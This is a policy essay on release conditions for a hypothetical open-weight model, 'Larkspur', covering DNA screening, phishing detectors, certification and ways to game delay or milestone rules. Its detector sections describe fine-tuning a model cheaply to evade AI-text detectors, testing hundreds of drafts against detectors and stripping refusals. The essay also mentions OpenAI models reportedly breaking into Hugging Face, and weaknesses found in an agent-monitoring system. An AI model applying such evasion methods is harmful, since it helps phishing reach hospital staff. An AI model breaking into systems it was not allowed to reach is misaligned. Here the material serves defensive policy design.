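Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to order its genome. IFP's paper treats live pathogens as a comparably important point of control, because modifying an existing virus is far easier than building one. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. A scientist with a legitimate reason to order dangerous DNA would also pass customer checks and could misuse it later. Screening that begins in October 2027 has no effect on DNA that people bought before then.

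A drafter can roughly estimate how much protection screening would provide. Suppose that 70 percent of the people Larkspur could help to cause harm would have to order DNA, and that screening stops 80 percent of those, or 56 percent of the whole group. Raising the screening success rate to 95 percent would increase the share of the whole group stopped to only 67 percent, because the other 30 percent never order DNA. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real values.

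Several sources give reasons to require more defenses than DNA synthesis screening. Gronvall calls screening only one of many measures and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat screening as one part of prevention, alongside detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them and responding. Monrad and colleagues now consider gene-length screening insufficient by itself because scientists have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces. Sentinel Bio has started a second program covering live pathogens, contract laboratories and automated laboratories.

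The objection is that a list of defenses could grow indefinitely, because every defense leaves some attacks possible and somebody can always propose another. Each addition also makes release less likely. If five defenses each independently had an 80 percent chance of being ready by March 2028, the chance that all five would be ready would be 33 percent. With two defenses, it would be 64 percent. Some defenses would take far longer than a year. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. If Larkspur's milestone required vaccines against every virus the model could help to make, the developer would probably never publish the weights.

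The objection is right about vaccines, but it doesn't justify limiting the milestone to mail-order DNA. The milestone should include a defense if it blocks a step that Larkspur makes easier and if people could realistically finish it before attackers get a substitute. Screening mail-order DNA and benchtop synthesizers meets the first condition, and might meet the second if substitutes arrive more slowly in biology than in hacking. Controls on who can buy live pathogens might meet both, since only a limited number of collections and laboratories supply them. Vaccines and outbreak detection meet neither, because they limit the damage after an attack and take years to build. Governments should pay for them whether or not anyone publishes Larkspur.

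## Making deployed classifiers a release condition

Larkspur's draft milestone covers software fixes and DNA orders. Neither would stop a criminal from using the model to write an email that persuades a hospital clerk to reveal a password, which can give access to even a fully patched network. To cover such attacks, a drafter could require classifiers to be in place before release. These programs label messages, images or network activity as harmful or harmless.

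### Hosted filters and external detectors

People use the word "classifier" for two different defenses. A hosted filter runs on the developer's own service and checks what users ask and what the model answers. An external detector runs where an attack arrives, such as an email service, a social media platform, a bank or a hospital's network. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without the hosted filter, but the email service still checks every message. Only external detectors should count toward a milestone, because if the rule required only "deployed classifiers", the developer could meet it with a hosted filter that does nothing about downloaded copies.

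Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review defenses against AI-written phishing. They note that screening users' prompts can stop an attack before the message is written, but only at a service that sees the prompts. Companies that host open models could add their own filters, but an attacker can pick a host that doesn't. Epoch AI encountered no safeguards at any host in its Firefox tests.

Some external detectors look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks a model's output as AI-made. Tse and colleagues point out that users can strip watermarks from an open-weight model's output, so watermark detectors shouldn't count either.

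### Why a 99 percent detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose one email in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99 percent of malicious emails (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). Out of a million emails, it flags 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Only about 9 percent of the 10,980 emails it flags are malicious.

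The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that are malicious. More than 5 percent of the email that Cloudflare analyzed for its customers in 2025 was malicious. Much of that was probably mass phishing, and emails written for a particular clerk are far rarer. The table gives results for the same 99 percent sensitivity under different conditions.

| Malicious share of email | False-positive rate | Alarms per million emails | Alarms that are right |
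|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 59,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,980 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,090 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 9% |

If a detector blocked 1 percent of a hospital's legitimate email, the hospital would miss referrals and test results and would soon switch the detector off. A milestone therefore has to set a maximum false-positive rate and name the traffic on which testers measure it. Without that limit, a detector that blocked every email would pass. A target for overall accuracy isn't enough, because a detector that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate when one email in 1,000 is malicious.

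*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 percent of phishing emails with no false positives. But the test used 363 phishing emails and only 18 legitimate ones. A detector with a false-positive rate of 15 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 18 right. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 legitimate emails without an error. The detection rate also depended on the mix of attacks, since Claude caught every AI-written phishing email but only 81 percent of the 53 ordinary ones.

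### How detectors do outside the laboratory

Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes a test in which researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by a GPT-4 model to three major email services. Gmail let 86 percent through and Outlook let 96 percent through. Yahoo blocked 90 percent, but it also flagged 58 to 66 percent of legitimate AI-written emails. The test was small and used one model, but it suggests that none of the three services would have met a strict target for both missed phishing emails and wrongly flagged legitimate ones.

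The same researchers built a detector that analyzes writing style, and it reached 96 percent accuracy on their own data. Chen and colleagues later tested ten detectors without retraining them, including what appears to be Teesside's style detector. That detector scored between 0.15 and 0.23 on phishing messages from six newer AI models, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

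Nine of the ten detectors did worse on AI-written text than on human-written text. The best, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and its score ranged from 0.19 on emails written by Claude to 0.64 on those written by Llama. Another detector fell from 0.57 to 0.01 when only the method of rewriting the emails changed. Chen and colleagues found a likely reason. When humans write the emails, phishing emails use more persuasive language than legitimate ones, but AI models make both persuasive, so the difference largely disappears.

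Many of these tests also cover only message text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analyzed 2.9 million real phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. About 13 percent carried images, PDFs or calendar invitations, and the PDFs often contained the whole deception, typically a fake invoice with a number to call. A detector that reads only the email body would have little to inspect in those cases. The test traffic for a milestone should include attachments.

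Email security companies publish results from real customers, but these are hard to reconcile. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Defender product missed 59 percent fewer serious threats than the next-best email gateway between February and April 2026. Its competitor Proofpoint reports that Microsoft missed 408 threats per 1,000 users over a year, compared with 238 for Cisco. The two companies used different periods and definitions of a threat, and each sells a product that its own comparison favors. A certifier would need results from a neutral tester.

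Researchers have done more field testing of detectors for deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real. Larkspur's milestone may not need a deepfake detector, but the results show how far performance can fall in the field. Researchers often report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 50 percent. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector with an AUC of about 99 percent on controlled datasets but 80 to 81 percent on deepfakes collected from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on a set of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, and that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on it.

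Better tuning can recover some of that loss. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised a simple open-source detector's accuracy on the same set from 63 to 81 percent, close to the best commercial product's 82 percent. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that detectors built by governments did notably badly on real political deepfakes, and suggests that this was partly due to a lack of updates. Even saving an image in the common JPEG format can significantly reduce a detector's performance, as Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*.

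There is much less evidence on detecting AI-driven break-ins, the attacks that matter most for Larkspur. AISI's simulated networks are undefended, so they can't show how often a hospital would notice an AI intruder. Testers could install commercial monitoring software on such a network, let Larkspur attack it, and record how far the model gets before the first alarm. They would also need to count false alarms on a real hospital network during normal work. Until someone runs these tests, a drafter has no sound basis for setting an intrusion-detection target.

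### Adapting a model until the detector fails

Anyone who downloads Larkspur can modify it in private. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, measured how much this can weaken detectors of AI-written social media posts. They fine-tuned four models on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets. The fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours. They wanted the models to sound like real users and did not try to evade detection.

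The best detector identified posts from the original GPT-4o with 99.9 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 71.6 percent on posts from the fine-tuned version, even though the researchers had trained it on posts from that version. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5 to 49.4 percent, which is no better than chance.

Defenders would rarely have posts from an attacker's private model to train a detector on. Dawkins and colleagues tested detection of posts from a small fine-tuned Llama model. Their detector was 86.4 percent accurate when they trained it on that model's posts, 78.2 percent when they trained it on posts from a nearly identical model, and 56.1 percent when they trained it on posts from the unmodified original. A detector trained on posts from the released version of Larkspur could therefore fail against a version that a criminal modified in an afternoon.

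These posts were short, which makes detection harder, and the detectors were designed to identify AI writing rather than malice. A milestone shouldn't rely on AI-writing detectors, because many honest people write with AI. Email detectors can also use evidence that better writing doesn't change, such as the sender's history or where a link leads. Park and colleagues found that senders asked the recipient to follow a link in 73 percent of phishing emails. But attackers can stop using links. The share of fake invoices with instructions to phone or make contact offline in some other way rose from 6.7 percent in 2015 to 46.9 percent in 2025.

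An attacker can also test emails before sending them, because many detectors are free to download or on sale to anyone. A criminal could have Larkspur write hundreds of drafts and check each one. If a detector has a 99 percent chance of catching each draft, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that gets through, and can then send it to thousands of people. Nobody would notice the repeated requests for new versions of the same fraudulent email, because Larkspur would be running on the attacker's own computer.

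### A test that allows modification

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the model after harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of no other such tests of a leading open-weight model before release, and they say the field has no standard procedure for them. A classifier milestone also needs a different kind of test, because it depends on whether other organizations' detectors can catch what the modified model writes.

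Testers have to remove Larkspur's refusals first. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) generated about 300 phishing emails with ChatGPT and Llama, but the models' safeguards made many of them unconvincing, and only 88 were good enough to use. A detector that passes a test like this has been tested on weaker emails than a criminal with an uncensored model would send.

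A better test could have five steps:

1. **Give an independent team the weights.** Its budget should match that of a professional criminal group, because, as Tse and colleagues note, such a group can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it.
2. **Let the team modify the model.** It makes several versions, for example by fine-tuning on real phishing emails or by connecting Larkspur to software that rewrites every draft a detector catches.
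3. **Let the team practice.** It can query each detector as often as a paying customer could, then send its best emails to test mailboxes on the live service.
4. **Keep some versions secret.** The detector's operator may train on emails from half of the versions. The certifier uses the worst result among the others, since attackers will use whichever version works best.
5. **Measure false positives on real mail.** The traffic should include attachments and legitimate AI-written messages.

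The sample size suggested for checking hospital systems, 300 emails with 20 or fewer misses, would also work for each secret version. Four or fewer false positives in 100,000 legitimate emails would show that the false positive rate is below one in 10,000. Hospital staff would have to review only the emails the detector flagged, and could do so without sending patients' information outside the hospital.

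The team should repeat the test every three months. This schedule is realistic because Microsoft already publishes its comparison quarterly. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, so attackers may get a much better open model within two or three rounds. Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again after any material change to it. The team should also retest when an operator replaces a detector or someone publishes a stronger model.

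An expiry date protects people only before release, because the developer can't recall the weights when a certificate runs out. The detectors must therefore have passed recently on release day, and someone must keep testing and updating them afterward. The milestone could read:

> The Developer shall not release the Larkspur weights to the public until the Certifier declares in writing that four conditions are met. First, detectors on the Detector List check every email, including attachments, sent to at least 95 percent of staff mailboxes at the Listed Hospitals. Second, each detector blocks at least 90 percent of malicious emails from every secret version of Larkspur that an independent team has modified to evade that detector. Third, each detector blocks no more than one in 10,000 legitimate emails, measured on at least 100,000 that the Listed Hospitals received. Fourth, each detector's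 operator has signed a contract to repeat these tests every three months for two years after release and to correct any failure within 30 days. The declaration expires 90 days after the tests end, or as soon as an operator replaces a detector or anyone publishes the weights of a model that writes more effective phishing emails.

The numbers are invented, and 90 percent may be too low to stop a determined attacker. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of the people who received a personalized, fully AI-written email clicked its link, compared with 12 percent for generic phishing. If a criminal sent such emails to 500 hospital employees, a detector that blocked 90 percent would let 50 through, and about 27 people would click. The real number might be lower, because the participants had signed up to receive marketing emails, but one stolen password can be enough for a break-in.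 The hospital's security staff would at least be able to see the attack from the 450 blocked emails.

The drafter could get more protection by requiring hospitals to use physical security keys for every login. A criminal who got a clerk's password then couldn't log in with it, however convincing Larkspur's email was. A certifier could also check for the keys without fine-tuning a model, though the keys wouldn't stop an employee from paying a fake invoice.

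## How each rule can be gamed, and who can certify a milestone

A developer can follow either rule and still publish weights while people are exposed, or keep them private for reasons unrelated to safety. No developer has yet released a model under a defense milestone, so most of the tactics described below are predictions. There is better evidence, from other industries, on how inspectors behave when the company they inspect pays them.

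### Gaming a fixed delay

The easiest way to game a fixed delay is to start the clock early. Larkspur's developer could open the model to three friendly banks in January 2027, call that the Starting Date, and publish the weights two months sooner than the rule's drafter intended. It could also open the service to everyone but allow each customer only a few requests a day. The visible signs would be a long waiting list, low usage limits or a price that no hospital could pay. Access can also be delayed without bad intent, as the EU cybersecurity agency's long wait for Mythos Preview showed. The clock should therefore start on the first day when every defender on a published list can make full use of the model, and stop whenever they lose access.

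The developer might also change the model during the wait. Suppose it trains a better version of Larkspur in December 2027, keeps the name, and publishes the new version in March 2028. Defenders would have had that version for three months instead of twelve. Outsiders might notice that the service had suddenly improved at security tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks hosted models for changes in their "fingerprints". It would be more reliable for the developer to publish a cryptographic hash of the weights on the Starting Date, like the hashes in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Anyone could then check later that the published weights were the original ones. A version with a different hash would need its own twelve months, unless independent testers found that it was no more capable.

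A company may choose the length of the delay to suit its sales plan. If it expects to replace Larkspur with a better commercial model in early 2028, waiting twelve months costs it very little, however long hospitals need to prepare. Outsiders should be suspicious if the delay matches the usual gap between the company's products, or if the company uses the same delay for models with very different risks. Commey recommends a release memorandum that lists the affected groups, estimates each group's chance of getting the capability with and without release, and gives the evidence. An outside body should use such a memorandum to approve the length of the delay before the Starting Date, because after that the company will know how well the model is selling.

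Defenders can waste a delay without meaning to. When the release is a year away, a hospital with a small budget may reasonably spend its money on this month's problems instead. If every hospital started on March 1, 2027 and needed 4.8 months on average, as in the earlier formula, about 92 percent would have their fixes after a year. If they all started two months before the release, only about 34 percent would have them in time. Monthly installation figures would reveal the problem in time to act, and subsidies that shrink every quarter would give hospitals a reason to start early.

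Under a fixed delay, the developer can also release the weights on the scheduled date even if the defense is not in place. This breaks no rule, and outsiders would see the company announce that it had kept its promise while installation figures were still low. Defining the date more carefully cannot prevent this. A drafter who wants a pure fixed delay can at least require the developer to publish the defense's measured coverage 30 days before release, so that a court or an insurer could later establish what the developer knew.

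### Gaming a milestone

A milestone has more parts to manipulate, and more people have a reason to try. Suppose operators have fixed 850 of 1,000 Listed Systems, or 85 percent. If the developer persuades the certifier to drop 60 unpatched systems from the list as obsolete, coverage rises to 90.4 percent although nobody has installed anything. The developer could also narrow the list of threats, for example by arguing that phishing is not a serious risk. An outsider would see coverage rise while the number of fixed systems stayed the same. The developer should not control either list, and the certifier should publish the reason for every removal, but not the names of vulnerable machines.

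Operators may meet the measure without being protected. For example, a hospital that knows the inspection date can disconnect a vulnerable scanner that morning and reconnect it in the afternoon. One warning sign is a cluster of results just inside the limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found such a cluster in Gujarat, India. Auditors reported that 73 percent of factories emitted between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put only 19 percent in that range. If many hospitals reported coverage of 90 or 91 percent, the certifier should order unannounced repeat visits.

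Plans are easier to produce than defenses. A DNA supplier needs only an afternoon to sign a pledge to screen its orders. Six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recently agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A certificate based on similar promises would cite roadmaps and budgets but no test results. The certifier should count only defenses that testers have tried to defeat. The developer could pay in advance for duties that continue after release, such as retesting email detectors for two years.

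Other organizations may never install a working fix, so the same hospitals would appear in the certifier's records month after month. Marks suggested fines in *Thoughts on open source AI*, but a hospital that can't afford a technician needs money instead, so the certifier should record why each system is still unpatched. The certifier may also fail to act, because an official will be blamed for approving a release that leads to an attack but probably not for asking for another study. The rule could give the certifier 60 days to answer a complete application, require written reasons for a refusal, and pass the case to another body if the certifier misses the deadline.

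Rivals may obstruct the milestone. Google and Microsoft sell AI models and also maintain software that hospitals use, so a competitor of Larkspur's developer could be responsible for some of the fixes. If it delayed them on purpose, an outsider might see that it resolved other people's reports much faster than those from Larkspur. A rival that operated 11 percent of the Listed Systems could block a 90 percent target by refusing inspection. The certifier should be able to replace a competitor's systems in the sample with similar ones elsewhere. Anyone who objects to a certificate should have to disclose their financial interests and submit evidence by a deadline.

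### When the developer profits from waiting or from release

Commey describes a developer's choice with a simple formula:

> Developer's payoff = profit − χ × harm to everyone

Here χ (chi) is the share of the harm that the developer bears, for example through lawsuits. While a developer keeps its model closed, it earns subscription revenue, collects usage data, and makes customers dependent on it. It gets these benefits whether or not the wait protects anyone. It earns nothing when a small security team uses free weights to stop an attack, so it may want to wait longer than is good for society.

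A company may also publish too early if it profits from open weights and doesn't pay for the resulting misuse. Commey notes that open weights can spread a company's technology, turn a competitor's product into a cheap commodity, attract tools from other companies and set a technical standard. The table gives an invented example of each problem, in millions of dollars, with a developer that bears 5 percent of the harm.

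| Effect of publishing | Hospitals are ready | Hospitals are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | −300 | +100 |
| Value to everyone else | +500 | +200 |
| Harm from misuse | 20 | 1,000 |
| Developer's payoff | −301 | +50 |
| Total for society | +180 | −700 |

The developer would make the wrong choice in both cases. Greater liability would solve the problem in the right-hand column, since a developer that bore more than 10 percent of the harm would lose money by publishing. A drafter could require insurance for the same purpose, though Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms. But greater liability would make the developer in the left-hand column even less willing to publish.

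A developer that cites unmet conditions to protect its subscription revenue would probably pay for few installations and never apply for a certificate. It might keep blaming the hospitals even after a rival had published a substitute. The best countermeasure is to let anyone apply for the certificate and to publish the certifier's answer. The developer could still keep Larkspur closed, but it would have to give a commercial reason. A drafter could also require the developer to release the weights within 90 days of the certificate, but then nobody could correct a certifier's mistake.

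Signs of a push to certify a milestone too early include pressure for a quick decision, an attempt to choose the certifier, and a new cloud product planned for release day. Liability helps, but the certifier must also be able to refuse certification without losing income.

### The developer or a paid auditor

Four kinds of organization could certify Larkspur's milestone.

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
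|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best | Profits from the answer |
| An auditor the developer pays | Has specialist skills | Could lose its next contract over an unwelcome report |
| A government institute | Takes no fee from the developer | Has few staff and no right to enter a hospital |
| A sector regulator | Can inspect and penalize operators | May know little about AI |

Developers already certify their own releases. OpenAI took comments from outside experts on its safety tests of gpt-oss, but it alone decided that the model was safe enough to publish. Self-certification can fail badly, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the plane's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent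 the regulator, but in internal surveys 39 percent of them reported undue pressure from management.

An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Duflo and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial in Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a certified private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator could cancel the certification of dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, although auditing a textile plant should have cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

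The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Repeat measurements.** Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
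4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. The factories also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

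The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. The regulator found the results convincing enough to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

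Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors without making them depend on the developer, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy. They don't recommend one yet because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat trial is a good reason to start with a common fund and random assignment. For Larkspur, the rule could read:

> The Certifier shall choose each inspector at random from accredited auditors that have no financial interest in the Developer or its competitors. A fund to which all covered developers contribute in advance shall pay the inspector a fixed fee, regardless of the result. A second auditor shall reinspect a random 20 percent of the same systems without notice.

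Suppose 35 of the 300 hospital systems in the sample lack fixes, but a dishonest inspector reports only 20, just few enough to pass. A second auditor who reinspected 60 of the 300 at random would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 15 false reports. The second auditor should also check reported failures, because a developer that earns more from subscriptions might prefer that Larkspur fail, whereas a factory in Gujarat always wanted a clean report.

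### A government institute or a sector regulator

A government institute such as AISI doesn't need the developer's money and has experience testing dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the end of 2025, while its US counterpart, CAISI, had much less. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models, and would rather have private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision. An institute can also come under political pressure, for example from a government that wants its country's models to spread.

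Unlike the other possible certifiers, a sector regulator, such as a health department that supervises hospitals, can order an operator to admit inspectors and punish one that does nothing. Penalties probably mattered in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories in the year before the trial. But a health department may be unable to judge whether a modified version of Larkspur can still break into a patched system. It may also hesitate to report that hospitals it supervises are unsafe.

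The work should probably be divided. The sector regulators would give randomly assigned auditors access to hospitals and DNA suppliers, and the government institute would test the model against the defenses. One public body should still sign the certificate, because otherwise each organization could blame the others for a bad decision or a delay.

### What outside evaluators can see and require

Brundage and colleagues found that, in late 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to models than ordinary users. Those with more access depended on voluntary, confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing and scope of evaluations and what evaluators published. An evaluator that embarrassed a company risked losing access to its next model. Outside safety evaluation probably employed only a few hundred people full time.

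Access improved in 2026 for at least a few organizations. AI companies shared models and non-public information with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the fall, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk report, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The two found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results.

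These evaluators still worked on terms that the companies had accepted. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR saw more than 70,000 messages and files when it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but that OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but readers had to rely on METR for that.

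State laws are starting to make some access compulsory. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication. California will set standards for AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from doing audits, and Virginia is studying a licensing system. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state Senate has voted to require independent tests for catastrophic risk, but that the House version lacks this requirement and the session ends on January 5, 2027.

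An annual audit might happen only once during Larkspur's closed year, so the certifier would need its own right of access. The certifier would also have to check that the developer had reported every flaw on the Fix List, which is hard if the developer controls the records. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. The best current audits reach the first level, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Until such audits are possible, the software milestone's independent search with Larkspur protects against hidden flaws better than the developer's signature does.

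These arrangements all concern AI companies. They don't give an auditor the right to examine a hospital's computers or send test orders to a DNA supplier, and most of Larkspur's milestone depends on evidence from those checks.

### Developers outside the rule

A developer in another country may follow neither a fixed delay nor a milestone condition. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety tests. Commey explains why neither the US nor the Chinese government can control such releases alone. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it already has. China regulates AI services offered to its own public, but it can't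 recall copies of the weights from abroad.

If a foreign company published a substitute for Larkspur, the rest of the fixed delay would protect few people. Work toward the milestone would still be useful, because a patched hospital is safer against the foreign model too. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese data laws and American security rules may keep each country's auditors out of the other's AI companies, but an American certifier could still inspect American hospitals without foreign cooperation.

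Larkspur's developer could claim that a substitute already exists because a foreign model matches Larkspur at finding flaws, even if that model is much worse at exploiting them. The certifier should run the same full set of tests on both models before accepting the claim. The developer could also send the weights to a partner abroad and let the partner publish them, although outsiders might recognize the model from its design or answers. The rule should forbid transfers to anyone who isn't bound by it, and it shouldn't rely on license terms to control what happens after publication. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the license prohibited this.

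Governments and companies can put some pressure on developers who stay outside the certification scheme. Public agencies could refuse to buy uncertified models, and hosting sites could refuse to carry them, though determined attackers would find copies elsewhere. Foreign developers may be easier to persuade to open a hosted service before they publish the weights, since some already do. Even Moonshot's short wait before releasing Kimi K3's weights gave AISI and CAISI time to publish test results first.

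## Writing a rule that combines a date with conditions

A fixed delay can end before hospitals are ready, and a milestone can keep weights private long after doing so has stopped protecting anyone. A drafter can limit both problems by putting a date and conditions in the same rule, but then has to specify what happens when they conflict. If a third of the hospitals are still unpatched on March 1, 2028, the rule could let Larkspur's developer publish, require it to wait, or assign the decision to someone.

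### Four ways to combine them

A rule can require both a minimum wait and milestones. Under this rule, Larkspur's developer couldn't publish before September 1, 2027, even if the certificate came earlier, and couldn't publish after that date without a certificate. The minimum wait gives testers time to find dangers that nobody expected, and it stops a developer from rushing a weak certificate through in the first few weeks. But the rule has no end date, so the weights could stay private forever.

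Under milestones with a cap that releases, the developer may publish when it gets the certificate or on March 1, 2028, whichever comes first. Nobody can then use an unmet condition to keep the model closed for years. But as with a fixed delay, the developer may publish while hospitals are exposed. A developer that is eager to publish also has less reason to pay for technicians, since it can release the weights in March anyway.

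A cap can instead require a decision. On March 1, 2028, a named body would have to either permit release or extend the wait for a stated period, and give its reasons. This avoids automatic release before defenses are in place, but the body may keep extending the wait. Each six-month extension can look like a small precaution, but five of them would bring the total wait to three and a half years.

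A drafter can also set a date and allow a short extension for a nearly finished defense, as Project Zero did with its 14-day grace period. Suppose vendors have shipped every fix by March 1, 2028, 85 percent of hospital systems have installed them, and technicians need another four weeks to reach 90 percent. If attackers take 12.6 months on average to find a substitute, they have only about a 7 percent chance of finding one during those four weeks, so the extension is probably worthwhile. The rule has to define "nearly finished" by installed fixes, or every late project will claim to qualify. The extension also doesn't help when a defense is only half built, so the developer could still publish too early.

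### What each combination does to the odds

Extending the window formula makes it possible to compare these rules. The illustrative figures below use Commey's baseline rates, at which, on average, defenders need 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) and attackers need 12.6 months to find a substitute (λ = 0.95). Protection again means that defenders finish before attackers get a substitute and before the weights are public.

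A six-month delay gives a 0.60 chance of protection. If a certifier who never makes mistakes permits release as soon as defenders finish, the chance rises to 0.725 and the average wait falls to 4.8 months.

Adding a six-month cap that releases brings the chance back down to 0.60, but it also shortens the average wait to 3.4 months:

> Average wait with a cap = (1 − *e*<sup>−μτ</sup>)/μ

Here τ is the cap in years. The capped milestone protects people exactly as often as the six-month delay, but it allows release 2.6 months sooner on average because developers don't have to wait for the date once the defenses are in place.

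Real certifiers do make mistakes. Suppose that while the defense is unfinished, a false certificate arrives at a steady rate of φ (phi) per year. Defenders now have to finish before the false certificate as well as before the substitute, so φ joins the other two rates:

> Chance of protection = μ/(μ + λ + φ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ+λ+φ)τ</sup>)

Without a cap, the expression in brackets equals 1. If φ is 1, the uncapped milestone gives a 0.56 chance of protection, which is worse than the six-month delay. The two are equal when φ is about 0.75.

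The share of false certificates is φ/(μ + φ), or 23 percent when φ is 0.75. At these rates, an uncapped milestone beats a six-month delay if fewer than about 23 percent of certificates are false.

The table compares six rules, assuming that the certifier can't sign anything during a minimum wait and always knows whether attackers have a substitute.

| Rule | Chance of protection, no false certificates | Average wait | Chance of protection, φ = 1 | Average wait, φ = 1 |
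|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| Milestone, no cap | 0.725 | 4.8 months | 0.56 | 3.4 months |
| Milestone, six-month cap that releases | 0.60 | 3.4 months | 0.50 | 2.8 months |
| Three-month minimum, then milestone | 0.725 | 5.6 months | 0.66 | 4.8 months |
| Milestone, with a review every six months that releases if attackers have a substitute | 0.725 | 4.2 months | 0.56 | 3.2 months |
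| Milestone, ending at once if attackers get a substitute | 0.725 | 3.5 months | 0.56 | 2.7 months |

The three-month minimum does best when the certifier is unreliable. It gives more protection than the six-month delay and a shorter average wait, because defenders often finish during the months when nobody can sign a false certificate. The cap that releases the weights when it expires does worst, since it adds another way for them to come out early.

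Ending the wait when attackers get a substitute does not reduce protection in this calculation, because attackers then have the capability before defenders are ready. The real benefit would be smaller than the table suggests, for two reasons. A certifier can see that a rival has published a model but may never learn of a theft. And even after a theft, releasing Larkspur would still help opportunistic attackers.

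The steady rate φ is also a simplification. Pressure for a certificate probably builds as a deadline approaches, which would produce more false certificates late in the wait. A certificate may also be false only because coverage is 89 percent instead of 90, which would do little harm.

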